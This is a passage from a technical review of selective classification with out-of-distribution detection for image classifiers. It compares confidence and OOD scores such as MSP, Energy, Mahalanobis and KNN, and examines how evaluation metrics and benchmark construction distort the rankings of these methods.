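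The argument also applies to more accurate classifiers than this one, which is wrong on eight out of nine ID inputs and which nobody would deploy. It requires only that the proportions among the known classes stay the same as q changes. Suppose one known label always has 90% of the known-class probability. The classifier is then right on 90% of ID inputs, and MSP is 0.9 everywhere, whatever the value of q. With ε1 = 0.3 and ε2 − ε3 = 1, the best selector accepts only inputs where q is at most 1/6, and MSP can't be used to identify them.

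Confidence can even be higher on OOD inputs than on ID ones. Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points in a plane, one of them missing from training. The same effect appears in one dimension when two equally common known classes follow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1 and the missing class follows one centred at 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. The exact confidence depends only on the distance from the boundary between the known classes. It is 0.5 at the boundary, x = 0, and rises to 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.9997 at x = 4, where an input is about 180 times as common among OOD inputs as among ID ones. MSP therefore has an AUROC of about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

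Narasimhan and colleagues also say that in the open-set case the best rule rejects an input when its MSP is above a threshold, the opposite of normal practice. This is algebraically correct but easy to misread as meaning that high confidence is itself a reason to reject. Their threshold varies with the input in a way that makes the condition equivalent to q(x) being too large. The examples do show that MSP's good record on OOD images depends on the images and isn't guaranteed by the definition of confidence.

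### Ranking by the chance of a correct prediction

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the hypotheses that the classifier is right about x and that it is wrong, rather than using separate ID and OOD distributions. The best score is p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c is the density of the inputs the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong, whether they are ID or OOD. Any increasing function of this ratio is equally good because it ranks inputs in the same order.

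Their approach looks simpler than a rule with two quantities, but on a mixed stream it leads back to r and g. With 0/1 loss, the correct predictions at x have density (1 − π)·p_ID(x)·(1 − r(x)). The wrong ones have density (1 − π)·p_ID(x)·r(x) + π·p_OOD(x), because every prediction on an OOD input is wrong. Writing k for π/(1 − π), the ratio of wrong to right is

(r(x) + k·g(x)) / (1 − r(x))

which equals p_w(x)/p_c(x) up to a constant factor. Accepting when this is at most θ means accepting when

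r(x) + [k / (1 + θ)] · g(x) ≤ θ / (1 + θ)

This is again a straight line in the plane of r and g, but its slope changes with the threshold. In the cost model, varying ε1 while ε2 − ε3 stays fixed produces parallel lines.

If η stands for θ/(1 + θ), the highest chance of a wrong prediction that the selector tolerates, the rule becomes r(x) + k·(1 − η)·g(x) ≤ η. This matches the cost model with ε1 = η and ε2 − ε3 = 1 − η, which describes an operator who loses 1 on any bad acceptance and η on any rejection, whether the input is ID or OOD. The rule is therefore Chow's rule applied to the whole stream. The tilt arises because raising the loss for rejections also raises it for rejecting OOD inputs, so g counts for less.

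At π = 0.2, the chance that a prediction is wrong is 18% for the rabbit, 37% for the tabby and 41% for the blurred pet. Heng and Soh's ratio therefore ranks the tabby ahead of the blurred pet, while the cost model with ε2 − ε3 = 1 ranks it behind. Both orders are valid. The tabby is less likely to be a bad acceptance but more likely to be an input that the operator can reject with little penalty, which the fixed difference in the cost model takes into account.

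The ratio suits an operator who considers all bad acceptances equally harmful and cares about the fraction of the whole stream that the system answers. It gives the lowest error rate at any such coverage, counting accepted OOD inputs as errors. An operator with unequal penalties needs r and g separately, as does one whose OOD share π varies, because p_w depends on π. At π = 0.02, the tabby's chance of being a bad acceptance drops to 9%, below the rabbit's 11%, so a ratio learned at one share can rank inputs wrongly at another.

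Heng and Soh also prove that MSP is optimal if it equals the probability that the prediction is correct. On a mixed stream, that probability is (1 − r(x))/(1 + k·g(x)). For the tabby at π = 0.2 it is 0.63, but a classifier with exact probabilities for pets would give an MSP of 0.95. So a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on ID data and still fail to meet the condition. The same problem affects their result that the gap between the two largest logits is optimal, because it assumes that MSP is optimal and that the remaining labels have negligible probability.

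Heng and Soh propose two scores that estimate p_c and p_w from the training inputs the classifier gets right and wrong. One fits normal distributions to the network's internal features, and the other measures distances to the nearest training examples of each kind. If all the training inputs are ID, even perfect estimates would give a ratio p_c/p_w proportional to (1 − r(x))/r(x), which orders inputs exactly as Chow's rule does and leaves out g. The distances may still be sensitive to OOD inputs in practice, but the optimality proof doesn't guarantee this. They are mainly interested in inputs that look different but keep a correct label, such as paintings of cats, where a classifier's past errors may be a better guide.

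### What "no single score suffices" means

In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues conclude that existing single-score methods are not optimal for the joint task. An optimal selector can still output a single number, r(x) + μ·g(x), which a network could in principle produce directly.

A score that is perfect for catching ID errors orders inputs by r, and a score that is perfect for catching OOD inputs orders them by g. The theory shows only that, in general, neither order is the best one for a selector. If r and g rank all inputs the same way, either is enough, because every weighted sum of them gives that ranking too. If one of the two is constant, the other is enough.

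Franc and colleagues measured the difference on artificial data with known distributions, so estimation errors could not affect the result. Each input is a single number. Three ID classes follow normal distributions centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs form a narrow peak at 3, the centre of the third class. The selector had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs.

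Ordering by r could not meet these limits because the classifier is confident near 3, where the OOD inputs are. Ordering by g met them, but with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted ID inputs, because g does not account for where the classes overlap. The fixed combination r + 0.2·g reduced the error rate to 14.3%, and choosing the weight to suit the limits reduced it to 13.3%.

They then replaced the limit on OOD acceptances with a minimum precision of 90%, which is slightly looser here. With an adjustable weight, the error fell further, to 12.9%. The error of the fixed combination stayed at 14.3% because its only adjustable part was the threshold, which the required ID acceptance rate had already determined.

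## How selectors are measured, and why standard OOD metrics mislead

The artificial example Franc and colleagues used to compare r, g and their combinations also shows how much a selector's rank depends on the measure.

### Four selectors on a line

Each input is a number x. The three ID classes are centred at −1, 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the ID inputs. OOD inputs make up a quarter of the stream (π = 0.25), and their narrow peak has a variance of 0.2. All four methods share the best possible classifier, which switches labels at x = 0 and near x = 1.86. It misclassifies about 20% of ID inputs, mostly around those two borders.

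The paper puts the OOD peak at 3, but a peak there can't produce the published results. Method A would get about 24% of its accepted ID inputs wrong, not the reported 15.7%, and method C's AUROC would be below 0.5. A peak at 2 reproduces both published figures, so 2 is almost certainly the value used. This changes the explanation for C's failure, because the OOD inputs then lie close to the border between classes 2 and 3, where the classifier is not confident.

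| Method | Score | AUROC | OSCR | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | g | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| B | r + 0.2·g | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| C | r | 0.76 | 0.86 | cannot meet the target |
| D | r + μ·g, any μ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.3% |

Selective risk here counts only ID inputs, and the target is again a TPR of at least 70% and an FPR of at most 20%.

Method A, the ideal OOD detector, rejects only inputs between about 1.1 and 2.9. This removes 95% of the OOD inputs, along with the ID errors at the border between classes 2 and 3. It keeps the errors at the other border, around x = 0, because no OOD inputs fall there. A ties for the best AUROC but has the highest selective risk of the three methods that meet the target.

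Method C, the ideal error-finder, rejects inputs around both borders. When it accepts 70% of ID inputs, only about 12% of those are misclassified, but it also accepts about a third of the OOD inputs. Tightening the threshold until only 20% of OOD inputs pass reduces ID acceptance to 58%.

Method D combines two scores with an adjustable weight. A accepts only 5% of the OOD inputs although the target allows 20%, so D accepts more of them than A does, within that limit, and instead rejects more of the errors around x = 0.

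### Why AUROC and OSCR rank A and C in opposite orders

Because AUROC treats a misclassified ID input as one to accept, every error that C rejects around x = 0 lowers its AUROC.

OSCR (open-set classification rate) instead leaves out the fraction of ID inputs that the selector accepts. Franc and colleagues define it as the area under a curve that plots the classifier's accuracy on accepted ID inputs against the OOD acceptance rate, so a selector can reject many correct predictions without lowering its score.

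When selectors A and C both accept 5% of OOD inputs, A accepts 70% of ID inputs, and the classifier is right on 84% of those. C accepts only 43% of ID inputs, but the classifier is right on 95% of them. At this point, C does better on the OSCR curve and A does better on the AUROC curve, although A gives about 59 correct answers per 100 ID inputs and C about 41.

The reversal depends on the denominator in OSCR. If the curve instead showed correct acceptances as a fraction of all ID inputs, needless rejections would lower it, and A would rank above C here. OSCR figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

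Franc and colleagues also found that the metrics disagree on real images, where the single-score method with the best AUROC never had the best OSCR. They propose instead reporting selective risk at a required TPR and FPR, and marking a method as unable when it can't meet both. This works well on the artificial data, but how informative it is depends on the limits. In their experiments on real images, they set the FPR limit to the highest rate among the compared methods, so no method could fail it. The selective risk of MSP on CIFAR-10 was then 0.68% with each of three OOD sets. With a limit that loose, the measure is the error rate at a fixed ID acceptance rate, and the OOD data hardly affect it.

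### Joint measures and what they assume

A selector's performance at one threshold is a poor guide to its performance at others, so researchers have proposed several measures that summarize performance over many thresholds or report it at the best one.

| Measure | What it records | Affected by the OOD share? |
|---|---|---|
| AURC on a mixed set | Bad acceptances as a fraction of all acceptances, averaged over ID coverage | Yes |
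| AUGRC | Bad acceptances as a fraction of all inputs, averaged over coverage | Yes, if OOD inputs count |
| AuSRT | Weighted sum of ID error rate and FPR, averaged over TPR | No |
| DS-F1 | Best F1 score from any pair of thresholds | Yes |
| DS-AURC | Lowest selective risk from any pair of thresholds, averaged over ID coverage | Yes |

AURC has a fault that appears even without OOD inputs. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that it gives excessive weight to failures near the top of the ranking. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs, which is tiny when the threshold is strict. Among 1,000 inputs, a failure at rank k adds

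(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/1000) / 1000

to the AURC. That is 0.0075 for a failure ranked first, 0.0047 for one ranked 10th, 0.0023 for one ranked 100th and 0.0007 for one ranked 500th. Moving a single failure from first place to 10th improves the AURC by more than correcting the failure in 100th place altogether.

A few highly confident failures can reverse a comparison based on AURC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores, each with its own trained classifier. One system had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but its AURC was worse because a few of its 446 failures were among its most confident predictions. Most of the images behind such failures were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may magnify mistakes in the test labels.

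Their alternative, AUGRC, is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk divides the accepted failures by the number of all inputs, whether or not the selector accepted them. A failure ranked first then counts about twice as much as one ranked 500th, where in AURC it counts about 11 times as much. With 0/1 loss there is a simple formula. If a is the fraction of predictions that are correct, and q is the chance that a random correct prediction outranks a random wrong one, then

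AUGRC = (1 − q)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC is the chance that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is a failure and gets a higher confidence score than the second. Better accuracy or better ranking always lowers it, which isn't true of AURC. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six datasets. AURC might suit an operator who plans to answer only the easiest few percent of inputs, but AUGRC seems the better default for comparing scores in general.

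Traub and colleagues define AUGRC for labelled data from the training distribution. To use it on a mixed stream, one can count every accepted OOD input as a failure, so that a becomes the ID accuracy multiplied by 1 − π. For a classifier with 80% ID accuracy, a perfect ranking then gives an AUGRC of 0.039 if 10% of inputs are OOD and 0.18 if half are. AUGRC therefore still depends on the OOD share, even though it fixes the problem at the top of the ranking.

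AuSRT does not depend on how many OOD inputs the test set contains. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues define the SCOD risk as (1 − w)·e/TPR + w·FPR, where TPR is the fraction of ID inputs accepted and FPR is the fraction of OOD inputs accepted. They find the lowest risk a score can reach at each minimum TPR, and AuSRT is the area under the resulting curve. OOD inputs affect this area only through FPR, so doubling the size of the OOD set changes only the sampling noise.

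The SCOD risk still needs a weight, and the main tables in *SCOD* use w = 0.5. With that weight, on the artificial data at a TPR of 0.7, A has a SCOD risk of about 0.10 and C about 0.23. C has the lower risk if the weight is below about 0.11. A fixed weight also implies different relative penalties at different points on the curve, because one term is a rate among accepted ID inputs and the other is a rate among all OOD inputs. With w = 0.5 and π = 0.25, an accepted OOD input counts 2.7 times as much as an accepted ID error at a TPR of 0.9, but only 0.6 times as much at a TPR of 0.2. AuSRT averages over all these penalties, including those at acceptance rates nobody would use in practice.

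### Thresholds chosen on the test set

DS-F1 and DS-AURC, which Li and colleagues introduced in March 2026, evaluate systems that, like their own, set separate thresholds for an OOD score and a confidence score. DS stands for double scoring. Precision is the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, recall is the fraction of all ID inputs that are accepted and correctly classified, and the F1 score is

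F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set. DS-AURC is the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of ID coverage, averaged over those levels.

Neither DS-F1 nor DS-AURC can be worse than the corresponding figure for one of the two scores alone. Setting one threshold so low that everything passes turns the double-score system into a single-score one, so the search over threshold pairs includes every single-score selector, and its best result is at least as good as theirs. Li and colleagues prove this and present it as a guarantee. But it holds even if the second score is random numbers, so a better DS-F1 or DS-AURC is no evidence that a second score would help in deployment.

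In their results, pairing MSP with itself lowered the AURC on CIFAR-100 with near-OOD data from 0.2026 to 0.2024. The system had not changed, because two thresholds on the same score accept exactly what the stricter one accepts. The gain presumably comes from taking the lowest risk within each coverage interval, and differences of that size between methods are not meaningful.

Fixing the thresholds before testing makes the comparison fairer. Li and colleagues did this in one experiment. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used MSP for confidence and ReAct for OOD detection.

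| Thresholds chosen on | MSP alone | ReAct alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

The figures are test F1 in percent. The pair still did best with thresholds set on the validation data, which is evidence in its favour, though from one experiment. But its lead over the better single score was 1.1 points, while the loss from setting thresholds without the test data was 5.9 points.

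Weights and other settings raise the same problem as thresholds. Franc and colleagues therefore report "tuned" scores, whose parameters they choose on the test data to find the limit of what a method could do, separately from "plugin" scores, whose parameters need no test data. For one two-score combination on ImageNet, tuning halved the AuSRT from 13.2% to 6.6%. DS-F1 and DS-AURC belong with the tuned results because they measure what a pair of scores could achieve with the right thresholds. They apply only to systems that threshold each score separately, which excludes the weighted sum of r and g.

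### The OOD share of a benchmark

The OOD share in a benchmark usually depends on how many images the OOD datasets contain, and designers seldom choose it to match a deployment. Franc and colleagues note that shares above one half are common in benchmarks and call them unrealistically high.

If a test set has ρ OOD inputs for every ID input, the selective risk that counts both kinds of bad acceptance is

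(e + ρ·FPR) / (TPR + ρ·FPR)

where e is, as before, the fraction of ID inputs that are accepted and misclassified. Two OOD sets that are equally hard to detect will therefore give different risks if one is larger.

This probably explains a strange result from Li and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, MSP separated near-OOD and far-OOD images from ID images about equally well, with an AUROC of 80.8% for near-OOD and 79.3% for far-OOD, and an FPR@95 of 54% and 57%. Yet the AURC was 0.203 for near-OOD and 0.368 for far-OOD, as though far-OOD data were much harder. They attribute the better near-OOD results to most methods being designed for far-OOD data, but that would predict better far-OOD results. A larger share of OOD images in the far-OOD sets would produce this pattern. At a TPR of 95%, OOD images would make up 36% of the images MSP accepted if there were one near-OOD image per ID image, and 70%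 if there were four far-OOD images per ID image.

The published F1 scores show that at least one far-OOD set was large. A selector that accepts everything has an F1 score of 2a/(2 + ρ), where a is the classifier's ID accuracy, so the F1 score at the best threshold must be at least that high. With an accuracy of 77.3%, a best F1 score of 27.2% for MSP is possible only if the test set had at least 3.7 MNIST digits for every ID image. With the same classifier, MSP's best F1 score was 31.5% on the validation data with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, but its average was 67.4% on the test data with CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Most of that gap must come from the different proportions of ID and OOD data, since CIFAR-10 was in both.

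The OOD share varies even within one category of OOD data. Among the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879, so mixing each with 50,000 ID images would give OOD shares of 49.5% and 10.5%. Mixed-set scores on the two sets aren't comparable, and neither are the averages for near-OOD and far-OOD data, unless the evaluator first weights the OOD inputs to give the same share everywhere. This is simple to do because e, TPR and FPR don't depend on the share, and the formula gives the risk for any ρ. An operator who roughly knows the share in deployment can use the same formula to recompute a benchmark's results for it.

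### ID objects in OOD test sets

All of these measures assume that the OOD test images are OOD, which was often false for ImageNet. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a 2023 study by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that widely used OOD test sets contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. In some sets, more than half of the images contained such objects.

An image labeled OOD that in fact shows a training class counts against a selector that correctly accepts it. Suppose a selector accepts 90% of ID images and 10% of genuine OOD images, and half of the images labeled OOD in fact show training classes. If it accepts 90% of those too, its measured FPR is 50% instead of 10%. Even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 75%. The mislabeling distorts mixed-set AURC further, because the classifier may label these images correctly and with high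 confidence. They then count as failures at the top of the ranking, where failures raise AURC most.

Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO ("no ImageNet class objects"), a set of images meant to correct the distorted rankings of detectors. The set is small because they checked its images by hand to exclude ImageNet's classes. Benchmarks based on CIFAR-100 need cleaning too. Li and colleagues removed 2,502 overlapping images from their near-OOD sets and 1,305 from their far-OOD sets.

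Balachandran found a different mistake in a benchmark of scanned documents. Its near-OOD split labeled memos as OOD, although both the model's training data and the detector's reference data included memos. The detector correctly scored them as in-distribution, so its AUROC was 0.326. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

An AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove that a benchmark has this fault, since MSP can rank genuine OOD inputs above ID ones. Balachandran therefore also checks whether a simple classifier trained with the ID and OOD labels can separate the two groups almost perfectly. A class the model has learned is easy to separate this way, but a new class that closely resembles the old ones often isn't. Across 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 showed the warning pattern, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty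 of the pair. The usual practice of taking OOD data from a separate dataset thus seems to avoid this mistake, though not the stray ID objects that NINCO was built to exclude.

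## Why scores built for OOD detection let errors through

Many newer scores beat MSP on OOD benchmarks, but MSP is often better for selective classification. This is partly because the metrics and test sets are flawed. The rest of the reason is that the newer scores often measure something that has little to do with whether the predicted label is right.

### From MSP to Energy

MSP and the Energy score, one of the best-known alternatives, both start from the logits v_k:

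MSP(x) = max_k exp(v_k) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

Energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(v_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves MSP unchanged but raises Energy by that constant. MSP therefore measures how far the top logit is above the others, while Energy measures how large the logits are overall. OOD inputs tend to produce smaller logits, a difference that lowers Energy but is lost in the softmax.

Here are both scores for three photographs, with invented logits for the classes cat, dog and rabbit. The cat and car photographs have the same logits as in the introduction.

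| Photograph | Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, labelled "cat" | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 4.14 |
| Dog, labelled "cat" | 4.1, 4, 0 | 0.52 | 4.75 |
| Car, labelled "cat" | 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.81 |

Energy separates the OOD input perfectly in this example because it scores both pets above the car, while MSP scores the car above the dog. But MSP is better for selection. An MSP threshold of 0.8 accepts only the correctly labelled cat, whereas any Energy threshold that accepts the cat also accepts the mislabelled dog.

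The dog's high Energy score is not an accident of these numbers. Taking the logarithm of MSP and rearranging gives

Energy(x) = v_max + log(1/MSP(x))

where v_max is the largest logit. If two inputs have the same largest logit, Energy is higher for the one whose label is less certain. A second label that is nearly as plausible as the first adds to the sum, so Energy treats it as further evidence that the input is familiar. In that sense Energy is right, since a photograph that could be a dog or a cat is probably a pet. But it is also a photograph that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

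Training does not directly make the overall size of the logits reflect correctness, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when all the logits rise by the same amount. Xia and Bouganis therefore expected scores taken from the softmax to be the best at finding ID errors, and scores that move away from it to be worse, even when they improve OOD detection.

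### Where Energy's advantage comes from

An OOD detector's AUROC is a weighted average over correct and misclassified ID inputs. If a is the classifier's ID accuracy,

AUROC = a · P(correct > OOD) + (1 − a) · P(error > OOD)

where P(correct > OOD) is the chance that a random correct prediction outscores a random OOD input, and the other term is the same for a random ID error. The corresponding figure for a selector is the chance that a random correct prediction outscores a random input that it should reject:

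h · P(correct > OOD) + (1 − h) · P(correct > error)

Here h is the fraction of those bad inputs that are OOD. The two formulas share only one term. P(error > OOD) appears only in the detector's formula. A score can raise P(error > OOD) by ranking errors higher, but this tends to lower P(correct > error).

Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and two scores both have P(correct > OOD) = 0.9. If P(error > OOD) is 0.6 for the first score and 0.8 for the second, their AUROCs are 84% and 88%. The second score would be four points higher on a benchmark, although it is no better at ranking correct predictions above OOD inputs.

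Xia and Bouganis found this pattern when they compared MSP with Energy on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained it on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and took OOD inputs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. When both scores accepted the same fraction of ID inputs, Energy accepted fewer OOD inputs than MSP, so it was the better OOD detector. But when both accepted the same fraction of correct predictions, Energy accepted more ID errors than MSP and about as many OOD inputs.

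Energy's advantage over MSP in OOD detection therefore came mainly from scoring misclassified ID inputs more like correct predictions. It separated OOD inputs from correct predictions about as well as MSP did. The classifier had mislabelled most of the ID inputs that MSP confused with OOD ones, so a selector loses little by rejecting them. This comparison covers one network and one OOD set, and results are more mixed in larger studies.

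### Scores computed from features

Other scores use the feature vector z, the output of the network's last hidden layer, instead of the logits. The final layer computes the logits as v = Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. A score based on z alone can leave out this step, which determines the predicted label.

The Mahalanobis score fits a normal distribution to the training features of each class, with its own mean μ_c and, in the usual version, a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. It is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction:

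S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest class mean, but a selector also needs the distance to the second-nearest. Suppose there are two features, the covariance matrix Σ is the identity, and the class means are (−2, 0) for cats and (2, 0) for dogs. Suppose also that the classes are equally common and their features are exactly normally distributed. A photograph with features (0, 0) is at distance 2 from both means, so it is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. One with features (2, 2) is at distance 2 from the dog mean and about 4.5 from the cat mean, so it is a dog with probability 0.9997. Both photographs get a Mahalanobis score of −4 because the score is the negative squared distance to the nearest mean.

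The Residual score is even less informative about the label. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length of the part of z that lies outside them. That length can be zero for a photograph halfway between dog and cat, and large for a dog in an unusual pose that the classifier labels correctly. KNN, another common score, measures the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training features, regardless of that neighbour's class.

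Xia and Bouganis point out that Residual and the size of the feature vector are far removed from the modelled label probabilities, and so should be poor indicators of whether a prediction is correct. In their ImageNet-200 test, the size of the feature vector hardly separated errors from correct predictions. Used alone, such scores fail to catch most ID errors, but they are natural to combine with MSP because they may add information about OOD inputs that the softmax lacks.

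### Comparisons on the joint task

In 2021, Kim and colleagues compared methods from the separate literatures on error detection and OOD detection on their joint benchmark. The larger version had 10,000 ID test images from ImageNet-200, 10,000 near-OOD images, and far-OOD sets of food, objects and places. Methods that needed outside images for training or tuning had to use a separate collection, so none could be tuned on the OOD images in the test. Methods that worked well for finding errors did poorly on OOD inputs, and popular OOD methods could make error detection worse. Deep Ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, was the most competitive method overall but left room for improvement on OOD inputs.

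Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a broader study, FD-Shifts, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They trained classifiers on six datasets, including wildlife-camera photographs and medical images, and used AURC to compare twelve scores on convolutional networks (CNNs) and nine on vision transformers (ViTs), a newer type of image classifier. Either MSP or a version of it averaged over 50 randomized passes through the network was best or close to best on every ID test set and every kind of shift that left the labels valid. OOD scores did best when the test images came from new classes far from the training data.

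These results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 show both sides. Max Logit is simply the largest logit.

| Classifier | Score | AURC, ID test set | AURC with TinyImageNet as OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | MSP | 0.070 | 0.321 |
| CNN | Max Logit | 0.088 | 0.270 |
| ViT | MSP | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| ViT | Mahalanobis | 0.021 | 0.222 |

Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified ID inputs from their tests on new classes so that those tests would measure only how well a score handles them. The last column is therefore not a full test of SCOD.

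Because the ID errors were removed from the test, Max Logit and Mahalanobis must have beaten MSP by better separating the OOD images from the correct predictions. Xia and Bouganis's explanation for Energy therefore does not hold for every OOD score on every dataset. If enough of the stream is OOD, this gain could outweigh the loss on ID errors. But the gain is not reliable. When the OOD images were house numbers, Max Logit on the same CNN did slightly worse than MSP, with an AURC of 0.544 against 0.533.

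Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can worsen MSP's performance. When the top logit leads the others by about 17 or more, a softmax in the standard 32-bit precision rounds the top probability to exactly 1. All such inputs then tie, although their logits could still rank them. For a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit precision raised MSP's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published comparisons, especially on very confident classifiers, may therefore have made MSP look worse than it is. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a constant first fixes the problem.

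### ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, looked more closely at what the newer scores detect. They built an OOD set of 31,807 images in 637 classes from the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the images show new objects but otherwise look much like the training images. They spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand, partly to avoid pairs such as "violin" and "viola" that people cannot reliably tell apart, and another six removing mislabelled images.

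They tested nine scores on 13 CNNs in two ways. The detection test measured how well each score ranked all ID images above the OOD ones. The failure test measured how well it ranked correctly classified ID images above both ID errors and OOD images, the same grouping as in SCOD. The table gives average AUROCs in percent for six of the scores and includes OpenImage-O, an OOD set from a different source, for comparison. ViM combines Residual with the logits, and ASH-B prunes and rescales the features before computing a score.

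| Score | Detection, OpenImage-O | Failure, OpenImage-O | Detection, ImageNet-OOD | Failure, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 90.0 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Max Logit | 87.9 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 88.5 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 88.7 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 88.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 65.9 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B is 5.5 points better than MSP at OOD detection but 1.7 points worse at finding failures. On ImageNet-OOD, none of the eight alternatives to MSP beats it by as much as one point at OOD detection, and all eight are worse at finding failures.

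Max Logit scores 0.7 points higher than MSP in detection on ImageNet-OOD but 2.8 points lower in the failure test, although both tests use the same OOD images. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared how the two scores rank each group of images. Both ranked the OOD images almost identically, and MSP ranked the correctly classified ID images slightly higher. Max Logit's advantage in detection came only from ranking the misclassified ID images higher, but a selector needs to rank those images lower.

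Yang and colleagues conclude that modern scores do better on earlier benchmarks only because they miss ID errors. This breakdown can't support so broad a conclusion, since it covers Max Logit on a dataset where the gain was small. The FD-Shifts results suggest that some gains are real, because there were no ID errors to miss in that comparison. Still, the failure test measures the joint task directly, and MSP beat all eight alternatives on both OOD sets in that test.

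### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) seems at first to contradict this account. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. An earlier study had suggested that detectors mostly separate correct predictions from everything else and often confuse ID errors with OOD inputs. To check this, they measured how well each detector separated OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs and, separately, from misclassified ones.

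The two results were strongly correlated, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.87 (1 means identical rankings). Krumpl and colleagues take this to mean that methods that separate correctly classified ID inputs from OOD data generally also work for misclassified ID inputs. If so, ID errors might seem to matter less than the earlier studies suggest.

But each point in that correlation is one of the 56 networks, averaged over all 21 detectors. The correlation shows that when a network's correct predictions are easy to tell from OOD inputs, its errors tend to be too. It cannot show whether detectors differ in how they handle errors, because the averaging removes those differences. Neither correlated quantity measures whether a detector ranks errors below correct predictions, which a selector needs for ID inputs.

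Krumpl and colleagues report that comparison separately. The figures below are AUROCs in percent across the 56 networks. GRAM is a score based on feature statistics from several network layers.

| Score | Correct against error | Correct against OOD | Error against OOD | All ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 | about 85 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

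The last figures for MSP and GRAM come from the weighted average given earlier, using an ID accuracy of about 76%. GRAM is the best detector of the three by the usual measure, and MSP is the worst. Yet MSP is slightly better than KNN and GRAM at separating correct predictions from OOD inputs. KNN and GRAM do better on the usual measure only because they are better at ranking misclassified ID inputs above OOD ones.

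MSP separates correct predictions from both ID errors and OOD inputs better than KNN and GRAM do, so on these averages it is the best of the three at any OOD share. If a stream contains as many OOD inputs as ID errors, the chance that a correct prediction ranks above an ID error or OOD input is about 88% for MSP, 76% for KNN and 70% for GRAM. GRAM is no better than chance at ranking correct predictions above ID errors.

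The study therefore supports Xia and Bouganis's account of Energy and extends it to other scores. But it contradicts the idea that OOD detectors only detect errors. On the network with standard training, all 21 detectors separated ID errors from OOD inputs better than chance, so their scores contain some information about which distribution an input came from.

The best detector also depended heavily on how the network was trained. The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 7% for the choice of detector alone. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors such as KNN and GRAM because they perform more consistently. That is reasonable advice for OOD detection, but not for choosing a selector, because KNN and GRAM are among the weakest scores on ID errors.

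The training method may also reduce MSP's advantage. In networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, which blend or splice training images together, detectors separated OOD inputs from ID errors about as well as from correct ID predictions. This suggests that MSP distinguishes errors from correct predictions less clearly in those networks, so it would be sensible to check how well it does so on labelled ID data before relying on it.

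### The "wrong questions" argument

Most of the criticism so far concerns selection, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that neither the newer scores nor MSP is sound even for OOD detection. A classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart, so it may never learn what distinguishes those classes from anything else.

One of its experiments trained a small network to about 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). The features it computed for photographs of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 54%. Nothing in the training required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, even though they are easy to tell apart.

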